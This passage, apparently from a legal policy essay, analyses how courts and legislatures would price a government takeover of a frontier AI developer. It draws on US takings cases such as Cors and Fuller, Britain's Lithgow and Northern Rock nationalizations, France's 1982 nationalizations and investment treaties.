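Leaving out this value can make a large difference to the price. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1970), a Supreme Court case, the government had taken more than 250 acres from a couple for a Kentucky reservoir, including 78 acres for recreation areas beside the water. The couple could claim the value of the 78 acres as lakeside plots only if that land had not been part of the project from the start; otherwise, they were due only its value as farmland. The Court held that the judge, not the jury, decides whether the land was part of the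 project, and that the original plans need not have named it. The land counts as part of the project if it became evident during planning or construction that land in that position would probably be needed.

A trigger law would not name a company either. The nearest parallel is an 1893 case about Rock Creek Park in Washington, D.C., on which the *Miller* decision relied. Congress had authorized a park of up to 2,000 acres without fixing its boundaries, and the appraisers had to ignore the prices of nearby land sold after the act passed, since officials might have chosen any of it. But Firm F has only a 20% chance of meeting the trigger within a year, so it is hard to argue that the firm is "probably" within the scope of the project from the day the law passes. A court would more likely start leaving out the value created by the government's demand when officials could see that a model was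 going to meet the trigger.

### Losses caused by the threat of a taking

The rule also protects owners when a planned taking lowers the value of their property. A power company owned the right to flood 1,540 acres beside the Dan River, in case it built a dam. The federal government then decided to build its own dam and took the right to flood the same land. Three justices thought the company's right had become worthless, because the company could never build its dam once the government had chosen to build one.

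The majority in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961) disagreed. They quoted a legal treatise that called it "manifestly unjust" for an authority to lower property values by threatening a project and then pay the lower price. The value of the right depended on how likely the company would have been to use it if the government had not been involved. The Court sent the case back to the lower court, whose award of $65,520 had in effect treated the flooding as certain.

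Firm F's shareholders could use this decision if customers left and the share price fell after officials announced the takeover. It would help them less with earlier damage, because the Supreme Court told judges to exclude losses caused by the prospect of a taking once the government "was committed" to the project. Years of threats and demands might not count as commitment.

Regulation that comes before a taking is another gap. The Cato Institute's *480.00 Acres of Land v. United States*, a summary that takes the owner's side, reports that the federal government discussed expanding Everglades National Park for more than 30 years before it took Gilbert Fornatora's land in South Florida, and that it had induced the local government to tighten its zoning, which lowered the land's value. A federal appeals court ruled against him. The Interagency Land Acquisition Conference's *Uniform Appraisal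 Standards for Federal Land Acquisitions* (2016), the official handbook for federal land appraisers, cites that ruling as authority that an appraiser must consider earlier zoning, because its effect was not part of the project's influence. If a regulator restricted Firm F's models two years before a takeover, the government would probably rely on the same ruling.

### A worn-out tug

In March 1942 the US Coast Guard sold a 47-year-old steam tug to the highest bidder, Cors, for $2,875. It needed a new boiler and extensive repairs. Cors spent another $5,699.78 on it, did much of the work himself with a crew of four, licensed it for towing and took it to New York. On October 15 the War Shipping Administration requisitioned it for the Navy, which wanted to use its steam to heat fuel oil and pump it into warships.

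The agency offered him $9,000. He took 75% of that, as the law allowed, and sued for the rest of the $20,000 he thought the tug was worth. The Court of Claims found that it would have sold for $15,500 and awarded him that price. The government admitted owing $10,500 but argued that the other $5,000 came from its own wartime need for vessels, and that the Merchant Marine Act of 1936 barred him from receiving it. The Act entitled owners of requisitioned ships to just compensation, but the value could not be "enhanced by the causes necessitating the taking or use".

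By five votes to four, the majority in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Cors* (1949) sided with the government on the law. The Court adopted a rule that a board of three judges had drawn up for the requisitioning program, and deducted any increase due to:

- the government's need for vessels, which had led to the taking;
- its earlier takings of similar vessels;
- a reasonably probable prospect that it would take more.

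Justice Douglas called an increase of this sort "a hold-up value, not a fair market value". But the government can deduct only the effect of its own activities in the market for the kind of property it takes. If wartime demand for cargo ships raises the price of rowboats, a government that requisitions a rowboat cannot deduct that increase. The board's rule did not deduct a general rise in prices or earnings, and Cors was entitled to whatever value his repairs had added. The Court held that on these facts the statute and the Fifth Amendment required the same thing. On that reasoning, a court could make the deduction for an AI company even if the trigger law did not mention it.

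Justice Frankfurter, writing for three of the four dissenters, accepted that speculation about a taking should not count. But nobody had been speculating on this tug, which the government had sold only seven months before, so that left the shortage of tugs to explain the higher price. If the Navy takes ten tugs from a harbor, commercial operators will pay more for the remaining ones whether or not the Navy ever comes back. The price would have risen just as much if a shipping company had bought the ten. Frankfurter thought such a price was a real one, and that nobody could work out how much of it was due to the government's demand in a wartime economy.

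He also quoted an exchange from a 1943 hearing that is closely relevant to AI developers. Judge Learned Hand, a member of the board, asked a lawyer for the shipowners about a small group that controls all of one vital commodity. If the government warned the owners that from a certain point they could expect no more "scarcity profit", could it later take the commodity without paying that profit? The lawyer's argument implied that it could not. Hand thought this would leave society rather helpless, but he declined to say whether the Constitution protected such a profit.

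### What the government's need had added

The Supreme Court did not know how much of the $15,500 to deduct, so it sent the case back for more evidence. In 1951 the Court of Claims decided to deduct nothing.

This time the parties counted the tugs in New York Harbor. There were 525, and 80 could do shifting, the *MacArthur*'s kind of work. The government had acquired 41 tugs (8%) before October 1942, but only four shifting tugs (5%). The judges thought these acquisitions had little effect on prices, and that the Navy's need for a floating oil heater could have had none. They adopted an official's finding that the evidence was too "conjectural and speculative" to support a figure, and that the amount was negligible in any case. Cors got the full $15,500, plus 4% interest.

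Finally, the government argued that tugs were valuable because the harbor was busy, and that the harbor was busy largely because the government was shipping supplies to its allies and fighting a war. The Court of Claims replied that thousands of people had benefited from wartime business in the same way. The government could deduct the effect of its need for tugs, but not the effect of its other activities.

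Chief Judge Jones dissented in part in *Cors v. United States*. He thought that deducting none of the increase in the *MacArthur*'s value was no more accurate than deducting all of it. The government had requisitioned 16 tugs while Cors owned the *MacArthur*, and German submarines had created a demand for almost anything that would float. Courts put a figure on pain and suffering without an exact measure, and Jones was willing to do the same here. He would have deducted $1,500 and awarded $14,000.

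In *Smith-Douglass Co. v. United States* (1953), the Court of Claims tried to sort out the causes of a much larger rise, in which the price of freighters went from about $20 a ton in 1939 to about $90 in June 1941. The judges counted the ships sunk, the ships built and the cargo carried. By mid-1941, neutral countries and America's future allies had lost 1,775 more ships than they had replaced. The US government had moved 50 ships out of commercial use for its Army and Navy, but it had also put 94 idle ships back into service and had 68 new ones built. Its own extra cargo was small. The court concluded that no substantial increase from the government's own demand remained to be deducted by the time the government took the plaintiff's ship, and let its valuation of $290,000 stand.

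That valuation was close to the market price in April 1942. By then the federal government had deliberately lowered prices to about $60 a ton by controlling routes and freight rates. The government therefore benefited from its own general regulation, much as it later did over the Everglades.

The clause at issue in Cors's case still applies to requisitioned ships. Under its current wording in *Title 46* of the U.S. Code, the value of a vessel "may not be considered enhanced by the circumstances requiring its requisition". Congress could copy the clause into a trigger law.

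### Value that the government could have withheld

A later case suggests a broader deduction. The Fuller family ran cattle in Arizona on 1,280 acres of their own and 12,027 acres leased from the state. They also grazed 31,461 acres of federal land under permits that the government could revoke. The government took 920 acres of the family's own land. A rancher would have paid more for those acres because of the grazing next to them, and the family wanted to be compensated for that extra value.

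In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the government did not have to pay for the value that federal grazing permits added to land it was taking. The Court reasoned that the government may not have to pay for value it created, or could have destroyed by using some other power. The government could have revoked these permits without paying compensation.

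This argument would be weak against an AI developer that trained its model itself, on its own computers. If Firm F needs an export licence to sell such a model, officials could compare the licence to a grazing permit and refuse to pay for any profits that depend on it, which would threaten most of the model's value. But in *Fuller* the government owned the grazing land. The Supreme Court also warned against taking its principle to its logical conclusion. A landowner near a post office can still claim the value of being near it, even though the government built it. Justice Powell, for the four dissenters, read *Miller* and *Cors* as excluding only increases in value that come from the undertaking that led to the taking. *Fuller* would be more useful against a developer whose model depended on classified data or on computers in a government laboratory.

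### Firm F's $900bn rise

Suppose Firm F's model meets the trigger and officials declare that it has. The trigger law requires just compensation but sets no price, so investors must guess what the government will pay. Before the trigger, the company was worth $1,000bn. Its shares now trade at $190 each, or $1,900bn in total, for the reasons in the table.

| Source of the value | Total | Per share | Under the project rule |
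|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the trigger | $1,000bn | $100 | Counts |
| Commercial prospects of the new model | $550bn | $55 | Counts |
| The state's emergency demand | $250bn | $25 | Deducted |
| Hopes of a generous buyout | $100bn | $10 | Deducted |
| Market price | $1,900bn | $190 | $1,550bn, or $155 a share |

The value added by hopes of a buyout is like that in Boomtown, and hardly anyone would defend paying for it. Without it, Firm F is worth $1,800bn, its value on the trigger date. That figure still includes $250bn because a private owner could charge the government emergency prices for the model, and *Cors* is the reason for deducting this amount.

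The exclusion covers only value that the US government's special demand creates. The government's ordinary contracts with Firm F would still count, because *Cors* concerned special or extraordinary demand. Purchases by banks would also count if the banks want the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, even though the danger that frightened them is the reason for the takeover. Like the traffic in New York Harbor, those purchases are business that the emergency has created for everyone in the trade. Allied governments' purchases would probably count too, since the Court of Claims did not deduct the effect of the war in Europe on the price of freighters.

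Suppose the state had already taken one of Firm F's rivals, and the rival's customers had moved to Firm F, adding $80bn to its value. The majority in *Cors* would deduct the $80bn because it results from an earlier taking of a similar company. Frankfurter, one of the dissenters, would pay it because it came from actual customers' spending.

The rule does not exclude the $550bn, because that value comes from the company's own discovery, which private customers would pay for even if the government had no interest in it. The discovery is Firm F's equivalent of Cors's repairs. The project rule therefore excludes much less than pre-trigger pricing, under which shareholders would receive $1,000bn and none of the rise. Pre-trigger pricing needs some other justification, such as an argument that it is fair.

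The government has a textual argument for a larger deduction if Congress copies the shipping clause. A model's dangerous capability is both the reason for the takeover and the reason customers want the model, so under a literal reading of the clause, the whole $550bn is value "enhanced by the causes necessitating the taking". But the *Cors* majority measured those causes by the government's demand in the market for the thing taken, and did not adopt the Justice Department's view that the clause covered every increase due to the war. A footnote left open whether other situations might call for a different measure. A court that accepted the literal reading would have to decide whether the clause was constitutional, a question the justices avoided in 1949 by finding that the statute and the Constitution agreed.

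### How a court could separate the parts

A court would not receive Firm F's value already divided into four parts. Under the appraisers' handbook, judges decide when the property came within the project, whether the rule applies and how to apply it fairly. Valuers then have to work out the amounts.

They could look at how the shares moved on particular days. The calculation would be easy if the shares rose from $100 to $155 when the company published its test results, to $180 when the Pentagon announced emergency purchases, and to $190 on rumors of a buyout. But news seldom arrives in such a clear order, and share prices also move for other reasons. Buyout hopes account for only about 5% of Firm F's market price, so the share's ordinary volatility could easily hide their effect.

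Contracts would be better evidence for the state's emergency demand. A valuer could compare what federal agencies pay for the model with what private customers pay for the same service, and work out how much extra profit the agencies bring. It would be difficult to know how long that extra profit would last. At a discount rate of 10%, an extra $25bn a year is worth $250bn if it continues forever, but only about $95bn if the emergency ends after five years. The shareholders would have an incentive to argue that the emergency will be short, because that makes the deduction smaller.

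The government's influence should at least be easier to see than it was in New York Harbor. Cors won partly because the government had acquired only 5% of the comparable tugs. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so taking one or two of them, or buying much of their computing capacity, would almost certainly have a noticeable effect on the rest.

The payment may depend heavily on where the court starts. It could take the market price of $1,900bn and subtract the $350bn that the government's demand added, or take the last price before the trigger, $1,000bn, and add $550bn for the new model. With perfect information, both methods give $1,550bn. If the evidence is poor, subtracting favors the shareholders, because the government has to show how much its own demand added. Cors kept his $15,500 this way. Adding favors the government, because the shareholders have to prove what an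 almost untested model would have earned, and could get little more than $1,000bn if they fail.

When federal appraisers value land, they exclude sales whose prices the project may have affected, according to the Interagency Land Acquisition Conference. Applying that rule to Firm F would exclude most trading after the declaration, which points towards adding. A judge who distrusted both methods could make a rough estimate, as Jones wanted to do for the tug, but a 10% error for Firm F would be $155bn.

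## Laws and treaties that fix the price at an earlier date

A legislature could avoid most of this work by pricing the company as of a date before anyone expected a takeover. Britain and France tried this for ordinary nationalizations, and the United States did something similar when it took temporary control of the railroads. Investment treaties contain a similar rule. These laws are the closest precedents for paying Firm F's shareholders a pre-trigger value, though none of them had a trigger.

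### Britain's aircraft and shipbuilding companies

Britain's Labour Party promised in February 1974 to nationalize the aircraft and shipbuilding industries, and it took office after the election on February 28. It needed three bills to keep the promise, and the Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act became law only in March 1977. The state took over the aircraft companies that April and the shipbuilders in July. In *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights decided claims by the former owners of seven of the businesses.

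The Act valued shares at their average price over a reference period, the six months from September 1, 1973 to election day. Almost none of the companies had listed shares, so valuers had to assume the shares had traded on the stock exchange throughout those months, which is an example of a valuation assumption. The government's accountants usually estimated the after-tax profits that investors could have foreseen at the time, then multiplied them by the price-to-earnings ratio of similar listed companies. The owners received government bonds, with interest from the day of the takeover.

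The government wanted a recent period, but not one in which the prospect of nationalization might already have moved share prices, which ruled out anything after the election. Share prices fell from mid-1972 until early 1975, so the period lay near the middle of the decline. The owners did not learn the terms until March 1975, more than a year after the period ended.

By the time of the takeover, most of the seven businesses were earning much more than in 1973.

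| Business | Pre-tax profit, year ending in 1973 | Pre-tax profit, last full year before takeover | Owners' estimate of value at takeover | Compensation | Compensation as share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Aircraft Corporation | £13.7m | £39.9m | £350m | £95m | 27% |
| Vosper Thornycroft | £1.7m | £5.5m | £37.7m | £5.3m | 14% |
| Vickers Shipbuilding | £2.2m | £3.7m | £25m | £14.5m | 58% |
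| Kincaid | £0.4m | £1.4m | £18m | £3.8m | 21% |
| Yarrow Shipbuilders | £3.0m | £3.1m | £16m | £6.0m | 38% |
| Brooke Marine | £0.4m | £0.9m | £5m | £1.8m | 36% |
| Hall Russell | £0.5m | £0.8m | £3.5m | £1.5m | 43% |

The estimates come from people who wanted more money, most include a premium for control, and the government never accepted them. Inflation also explains some of the growth, since retail prices rose by about 80% between January 1974 and April 1977. Even so, the payment for Vosper Thornycroft was less than the company's pre-tax profit for one year.

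A price fixed in advance gives owners a reason to take money out of the company before the takeover. If Firm F's shareholders were sure to get $100 a share, a special dividend of $10 would be pure gain. The British Act therefore capped dividends after the reference period and let the government recover losses from unusual transactions. The government deducted £19.7m from the British Aircraft Corporation's compensation, mainly because of a £15m special dividend in 1974.

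The Conservatives returned to power in 1979 and said the terms were "grossly unfair to some of the companies". They kept the terms anyway, because many people had already sold shares based on them.

### Why the owners lost in Strasbourg

The owners accepted that Britain could nationalize their companies and disputed only the price. They relied on a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights that protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions. The protocol does not mention compensation, but the European Court of Human Rights held that a state must normally pay an amount "reasonably related" to the property's value. The amount can be below full market value if the state is pursuing economic reform or social justice. The Court also gave national legislatures wide discretion over nationalization, and would overrule them only if their judgment was "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

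The owners mainly complained that Britain had paid 1974 prices for companies it took over in 1977. They argued that if the government was worried about nationalization distorting share prices, valuers could have ignored that effect, since the prices were hypothetical anyway. The judges replied that nobody drafting the law could have known how large the distortion would be. A later date might also have hurt the owners. The main index of industrial shares fell from an average of 317 in February 1974 to 160 that December, although it had recovered to 415 by April 1977.

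The judges gave several reasons why the state could keep the growth:

- Parliament had to set one formula in advance for a whole industry.
- The state would also have borne the loss if a company had declined.
- Government aid and other outside factors might explain part of the growth.
- The formula already counted any growth that a prudent investor could have foreseen in 1974.

They gave similar answers on inflation and control. Owners had kept a limited right to dividends until the takeover, and other shareholders had no protection against inflation either. The state did not have to pay what a bidder might have offered for control, because it was taking the shares by compulsion rather than bidding for them.

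The owners lost by 13 votes to 5 on their complaint about the growth of their companies, and by 17 to 1 on their other complaints about the price. The five dissenters accepted that a reference period could come before the law if the gap was reasonable. But the dispute in Parliament had lengthened the gap by about 18 months, and the Act had no way of adjusting the price. They thought the results for Kincaid, Vosper Thornycroft and Brooke Marine were disproportionate, at least if the owners' uncontested figures were right.

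*Lithgow* is the best precedent for pre-trigger pricing because the Court let the state keep several years of growth that the owners had partly created. One of the Court's reasons was that Britain had undertaken to pay the old price for declining companies as well as growing ones, although it dropped one shipbuilder, Drypool, that had become insolvent. That reason applies poorly to a trigger law, under which the state buys Firm F only if the new model succeeds. In the 80% of cases in which no model meets the trigger, the shareholders keep a company worth $800bn and the state bears none of the loss.

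### France's three-year average

France had a similar dispute after François Mitterrand became president in 1981, but the owners won. Parliament voted that December to nationalize five industrial groups, 36 banks and two financial companies, according to the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 26 janvier* (1982). For listed shares, half the price came from the average share price from 1978 to 1980, a quarter from the company's net book value, and a quarter from ten times its average annual profit.

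Opposition members of parliament referred the nationalization law to France's constitutional court before it took effect. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 81-132 DC du 16 janvier 1982* (1982) upheld the nationalizations but rejected the price. The Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 requires "just" compensation, paid in advance. The judges took this to mean compensation for the owners' loss on the day the shares changed hands, ignoring any effect the expected nationalization had on the shares' value.

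The judges allowed Parliament to estimate that loss from older share prices, because the prospect of nationalization had affected recent ones. But they objected that the formula made no correction for inflation and treated rising and falling companies alike. If one share had risen steadily from 60 to 140 francs over the three years and another had fallen steadily from 140 to 60, both would have averaged 100 francs.

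The other half of the formula should have corrected such errors, but it left out the assets and profits of subsidiaries. Two similar groups could therefore get very different prices if they organized their accounts differently. The law also deprived shareholders of their dividends for 1981. The judges concluded that the formula treated owners unequally and in many cases substantially undervalued their shares. They said that speed and simplicity could not justify errors of that size.

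The price could not be separated from the rest of the law, so the government had to go back to Parliament. The revised law used each listed company's best monthly average share price between October 1980 and March 1981, before Mitterrand's election. It added 14% for inflation and an allowance for the missing dividends. The Conseil constitutionnel approved the revised law in February 1982, and the state paid considerably more.

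The Conseil constitutionnel did not object to payment in bonds. The owners would receive the bonds on the day they lost their shares and could sell them immediately. The bonds paid the market rate on government debt, and the state would redeem them over 15 years.

Under the French rule, an old share price can be used as evidence of what the company is worth on the day of the takeover. It would be poor evidence for Firm F, because a new model has raised the firm's value from $1,000bn to $1,800bn. The prospect of nationalization did not cause that rise, so a French court would have little reason to exclude it from the valuation.

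### American railroads in the First World War

On December 28, 1917, the US government took control of the country's railroads to move troops and supplies. In *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*, President Wilson told investors he would ask Congress to guarantee each railroad its average income over the three years ending June 30, 1917. The owners kept their shares and tracks, so the payment was for temporary use.

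The Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918), passed in March 1918, let the president agree to pay each railroad up to its average annual earnings over three earlier years. A railroad that had earned $8m, $10m and $12m in those years could get up to $10m a year under federal control. If the government agreed to pay the full $10m, it kept the extra $5m when the railroad earned $15m and covered the $4m shortfall when it earned $6m. The government also had to return the railroads in substantially as good repair as it had found them. It kept them until March 1920, according to History.com's *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads*.

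A railroad could reject the president's offer and take its claim to a board of three referees, then to the Court of Claims. Meanwhile, the president could pay it up to 90% of the estimated amount.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Marion & Rye Valley Railway Company v. United States* (1926) shows that the formula did little to bind courts. Wilson's proclamation covered every railroad in the country, but federal officials never ran this small one, which kept its earnings as before. The company still claimed $14,425.94 for six months, based on half its average annual income. The Court awarded nothing because the company had suffered no loss. The three-year average only limited what the president could offer. Without an agreement, the ordinary rules on takings applied, and the company had to prove its loss.

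Average past income would be a poor measure for an AI developer under temporary control. With losses as large as Anthropic's, a three-year average could be negative. The U.S. Congress let the president agree to a different amount if "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made the average plainly unfair to a railroad. That exception would probably cover every leading AI developer.

### What investment treaties promise

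Foreign shareholders may have rights that domestic ones lack. In *Lithgow*, the British owners argued that they should get the compensation international law requires for foreigners, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected the argument. It reasoned that foreigners are more exposed to a country's laws because they usually have no vote there, and that a state may ask its own citizens to bear more of the burden of a reform.

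Many countries protect foreign investors by treaty. Global Arbitration Review's *Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2020) notes that the American model treaties of the early 1980s already covered expropriation and let investors take a government to arbitration after a six-month wait. The 2012 American model requires compensation at the fair market value immediately before the expropriation, ignoring any change in value caused by earlier knowledge of it. CETA, the trade agreement between Canada and the European Union, instead moves the valuation date to the moment before the expropriation or before the impending expropriation became known, whichever is earlier.

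The treaty wording could add $250bn to Firm F's award. After the declaration, the company has a market value of $1,900bn, including $100bn from hopes of a generous buyout and $250bn from the government's emergency demand. The project rule excludes both amounts and gives $1,550bn. An arbitration panel using the American treaty wording would deduct the $100bn, but that wording does not clearly exclude the $250bn, so the panel could award $1,800bn. The government could still argue that emergency prices are not fair market value.

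If the public learned of the model and the takeover at the same time, the valuation date under CETA's wording might be just before the declaration. The company's market value was then $1,000bn, although a buyer who had seen the test results would have paid $1,800bn. The panel would have to decide how much the hypothetical buyer knew. The government might go further and argue that everyone had known about the takeover since the trigger law passed, but a 20% chance of a takeover within a year hardly makes an expropriation "impending".

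### Which foreign investors could use a treaty

Foreign funds and companies have invested heavily in American AI developers, but many come from countries without a suitable treaty. GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds, was a lead investor in Anthropic's $30bn funding round in February 2026. The table covers GIC and other well-known investors, assuming they still hold their shares.

| Investor | Developer | Treaty with the United States | Can the investor start arbitration itself? |
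|---|---|---|---|
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Free trade agreement, 2004 | Yes |
| SK Telecom (South Korea) | Anthropic | Free trade agreement, 2012 | Yes |
| Oman Investment Authority | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Free trade agreement, 2009 | Yes |
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI | Friendship treaty, 1953 | No, but Japan could bring a case |
| Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan (Canada) | Anthropic | USMCA, 2020 | No, but Canada could bring a case |
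| MGX (United Arab Emirates) | OpenAI and Anthropic | No investment treaty | No |

An investor not covered by a treaty might move its shares to a company in Singapore. It would have to do so early, since arbitrators have dismissed claims by investors who reorganized after a dispute became foreseeable. The tobacco company Philip Morris lost a case against Australia in 2015 for that reason. A trigger law would give investors years to reorganize, but it would also make a dispute easier to foresee.

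The bigger obstacle is national security. The agreement with Singapore lets a government take any measure it considers necessary for its essential security, and seizing a dangerous AI model is an obvious example. GIC could reply that security might justify the takeover but not a refusal to pay for it. SK Telecom would have more trouble, because the Korean agreement requires arbitrators to accept the security exception whenever a government invokes it.

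### How much freedom each legislature has

Suppose Britain, France and the United States each had a company like Firm F and passed the same law, which would pay shareholders the pre-trigger value of $1,000bn for a company worth $1,800bn.

That price would be most likely to survive a legal challenge if Britain's Parliament set it, because British judges can declare an Act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights but cannot strike it down. Parliament used its freedom to set compensation again when it nationalised Northern Rock in 2008. At the European Court of Human Rights, the government could point out that $1,000bn is about 56% of the company's value, a larger share than the owners of six of the seven businesses in *Lithgow* estimated they had received. It would still have to answer the objection that it buys only successful companies.

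The French parliament could choose the method of valuation, but the result would have to come close to the company's value on the day of the takeover. A price of $1,000bn would probably not meet that requirement. In the United States, Congress could tell officials to offer $1,000bn and no more, as it did with the railroads, but shareholders could still ask a court for the rest.

None of these legislatures could change a treaty by passing a domestic law. The takeover would still be valid, but the state might owe some foreign shareholders extra. If the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's price, a British holder of 1% of the company would receive $10bn, while a foreign holder of 1% with a treaty on the American model could claim $18bn.

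## Firms that depend on state support: Northern Rock and AIG

Britain valued its shipbuilders, and France its banks, as of an earlier date. A state can instead value a company on the day of the takeover and tell the valuer to ignore the effect of public money. Britain did this when it nationalized the bank Northern Rock in February 2008. Shareholders received nothing for shares with a market value of about £379m.

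An AI developer could end up in a similar position. Anthropic has plenty of cash for now, but it has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. If investors lost confidence in such a company, the government might rescue it first and take it over later.

### The run on the bank

Northern Rock had been a building society, a lender owned by its members, until it became a listed company in 1997 and gave its depositors shares. By 2007 it was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. It relied much less on savers' deposits than most British banks, and more on borrowing from other financial institutions and selling bonds backed by its mortgages. In August 2007, trouble with risky American mortgages froze both sources of money. The bank's own mortgages were of good quality and its assets still exceeded its debts, but it could not replace the loans falling due.

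On the evening of September 13 the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for help. Over the next few days depositors withdrew £4.45bn, nearly a fifth of the total. The Bank of England began lending on September 14, and three days later the government promised to guarantee existing deposits. By October 9 Northern Rock had used almost all of the first loan. The Bank of England then agreed to lend more, on condition that it could demand repayment at any time. By the end of the year it had lent about £27bn, and the Treasury had guaranteed another £29bn.

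Northern Rock's share price followed the news. According to the High Court's *SRM Global Master Fund LP v The Commissioners of Her Majesty's Treasury* (2009), it fell from 639p on September 13 to 132p on October 1, was back up to 274p on October 10, the day after the second loan, and was down to 74p in November. Two hedge funds, SRM and RAB, which started buying after the Bank of England had stepped in, ended up with almost 20% of the shares.

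On January 21, 2008, the Treasury said that it might nationalize the bank and that, if it did, it would not pay shareholders for value that depended on taxpayers' support. Both funds bought more shares in February anyway. By then only two private rescue plans remained, one from a group led by Virgin and one from the bank's managers, and the government rejected both because they needed continued public support. Parliament passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act on February 21, and the next day the state took over the shares, which had last traded at 90p.

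### What the valuer had to assume

The Act required the valuer to assume that the Bank of England and the Treasury had withdrawn all financial assistance and would provide no more, apart from the Bank's ordinary dealings with commercial banks. A compensation order in March also required the valuer to assume that Northern Rock could not continue as a going concern and was in administration. Administration is a British insolvency procedure in which an outside manager takes over a failed company, mainly for the benefit of its creditors.

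Both sides later agreed that the March order had made no difference. Northern Rock would have gone into administration without public support, so the Act's own assumptions already implied administration.

The Treasury appointed an accountant, Andrew Caldwell, as independent valuer in September 2008. He told shareholders in December 2009 that he expected to value their shares at nothing. He confirmed this in March 2010 and again in October, after some shareholders asked for a review.

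### Why the courts accepted it

The shareholders sued before Caldwell had reached any conclusion. They accepted that the government could nationalize the bank and challenged only the assumptions, which they said breached their property rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. The High Court rejected the challenge in February 2009. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. In September 2007 Northern Rock could not pay its debts as they fell due, and nobody except the state would lend to it.
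2. It would have had to stop trading at any time before the nationalization if the state had withdrawn its support.
3. Neither the bank nor its shareholders had any right to that support.
4. If the state had nationalized the bank in September instead of lending to it, it could fairly have paid the price of a failed bank.
5. The fact that it lent money in the meantime did not oblige it to pay more in February.

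The shareholders disputed the third step, saying they had reasonably expected the Bank of England to keep lending until the markets recovered. The judges replied that 31 British banks had failed since the banking crisis of the mid-1970s, and that the Bank had acted as lender of last resort only four times before Northern Rock. The Bank was also careful not to let anyone count on its help. The judges added that, in any case, an expectation of help could not raise the compensation unless the state had a legal duty to provide it.

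Investors, however, pay for anything that is likely to happen, whether or not they have a right to it, so the 90p share price must have included some hope of further support. If the state had to compensate shareholders for that hope, it would be paying for value created by the expectation of its own help. American courts leave out hopes of a generous buyout for much the same reason.

The shareholders also blamed the regulators. The head of the Financial Services Authority had admitted that it had not supervised Northern Rock rigorously enough. The judges answered that the bank's managers were mainly responsible, and that the regulators owed their duties to depositors and the financial system, not to shareholders. On that reasoning, Firm F's owners could not claim more money on the grounds that a safety regulator had failed to notice a dangerous model in time.

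The shareholders relied on one case that would be more useful to Firm F. In 1977 a Swiss collector called Beyeler bought a Van Gogh in Italy through an agent, and the Italian authorities were not told who the real buyer was. They found out by the end of 1983 but waited until 1988 to use their right to buy the painting, and then paid the 1977 price. The Strasbourg court held that Italy had unjustly enriched itself. The High Court saw nothing comparable in the treatment of Northern Rock. But a European government would be acting similarly to Italy if it knew that a model had met the trigger, waited a few years while the company grew, and then paid the pre-trigger value.

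The Court of Appeal upheld the High Court's decision in July 2009, and the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal. Dennis Grainger, a former employee who had lost his savings in the bank's shares, then complained to the European Court of Human Rights with other shareholders, including the two hedge funds. Seven judges unanimously dismissed the complaint as manifestly ill-founded in *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012).

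They accepted that a state can take property without compensation only in exceptional circumstances. But they thought the British law had not fixed the compensation at nothing, because Caldwell could have found some value if the bank's assets had been enough to cover its losses. They also gave weight to moral hazard, the risk that people behave less carefully when somebody else will bear the loss. If Northern Rock's shareholders could keep the value created by a rescue, the owners and managers of other banks might take more risks in the hope of being rescued too.

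Britain weakened that argument by applying it inconsistently. Northern Rock's shareholders pointed out that barely a year later two larger banks, RBS and HBOS, had received more than £60bn of secret support, and that those banks' shareholders had kept shares that still had value. The judges did not address the comparison. *Right to Property and Bank Nationalizations*, an article in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, argues that the court was wrong to defer completely to the state and should have treated people who had lost their savings differently from investment funds.

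### Solvent, with well-secured loans

The shareholders' best argument was that Northern Rock had never been bankrupt in the ordinary sense. Its balance sheet showed assets of £106.3bn and debts of £104.7bn. The Bank of England held security worth about 2.17 times what it was owed, so its loans were very safe, and it charged a penal rate of interest. The chancellor, Alistair Darling, told Parliament that Northern Rock would repay the loans in full. The shareholders argued that the state was like somebody who saves a perishable asset from destruction and deserves a reward for it, but not the asset itself.

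If a lender has charged a full price for a safe loan, it is hard to see why it should also take over the borrower's business. The High Court answered that the state's support had no market price, because nobody else was offering any.

Caldwell's calculation shows how the bank's surplus disappeared. He assumed that Northern Rock had paid back all £25.4bn just before the nationalization. To raise the money, it would have used some cash and government bonds and then sold mortgages with a book value of £27.1bn. Few buyers had that much money in February 2008, so he assumed the mortgages would sell for 15% less than book value, a loss of £4.1bn.

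| | Actual balance sheet, February 2008 | After the assumed repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | £106.3bn | £76.9bn |
| Debts | £104.7bn | £79.3bn |
| Surplus or deficit | £1.6bn surplus | £2.4bn deficit |

The result depended heavily on the discount. At 5%, the loss would have been about £1.2bn, leaving a surplus of about £0.4bn. A discount above about 6.6% would have eliminated the surplus.

More than 440 former shareholders challenged the valuation. Harbinger, an investment fund that had held an interest in preference shares (the British name for preferred shares), made most of the arguments in the Upper Tribunal case, *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011). It said the law required Caldwell to assume only that the Bank of England had asked for its money back. On that assumption, Harbinger argued, an administrator could have sold the mortgages gradually over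 about five years, repaid all the creditors and had enough left for the preference shareholders, with a little for the ordinary shareholders.

The tribunal disagreed, partly because a state that waits years for repayment is still supporting the bank. It thought a 15% discount was, if anything, generous to the shareholders, and Harbinger's own expert had accepted the figure. The tribunal could not have set a price itself. It could only have sent the decision back to Caldwell if the decision was unreasonable. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds Northern Rock valuation* (2013) reports that Harbinger lost its appeal by two votes to one. Caldwell's barristers belong to those chambers.

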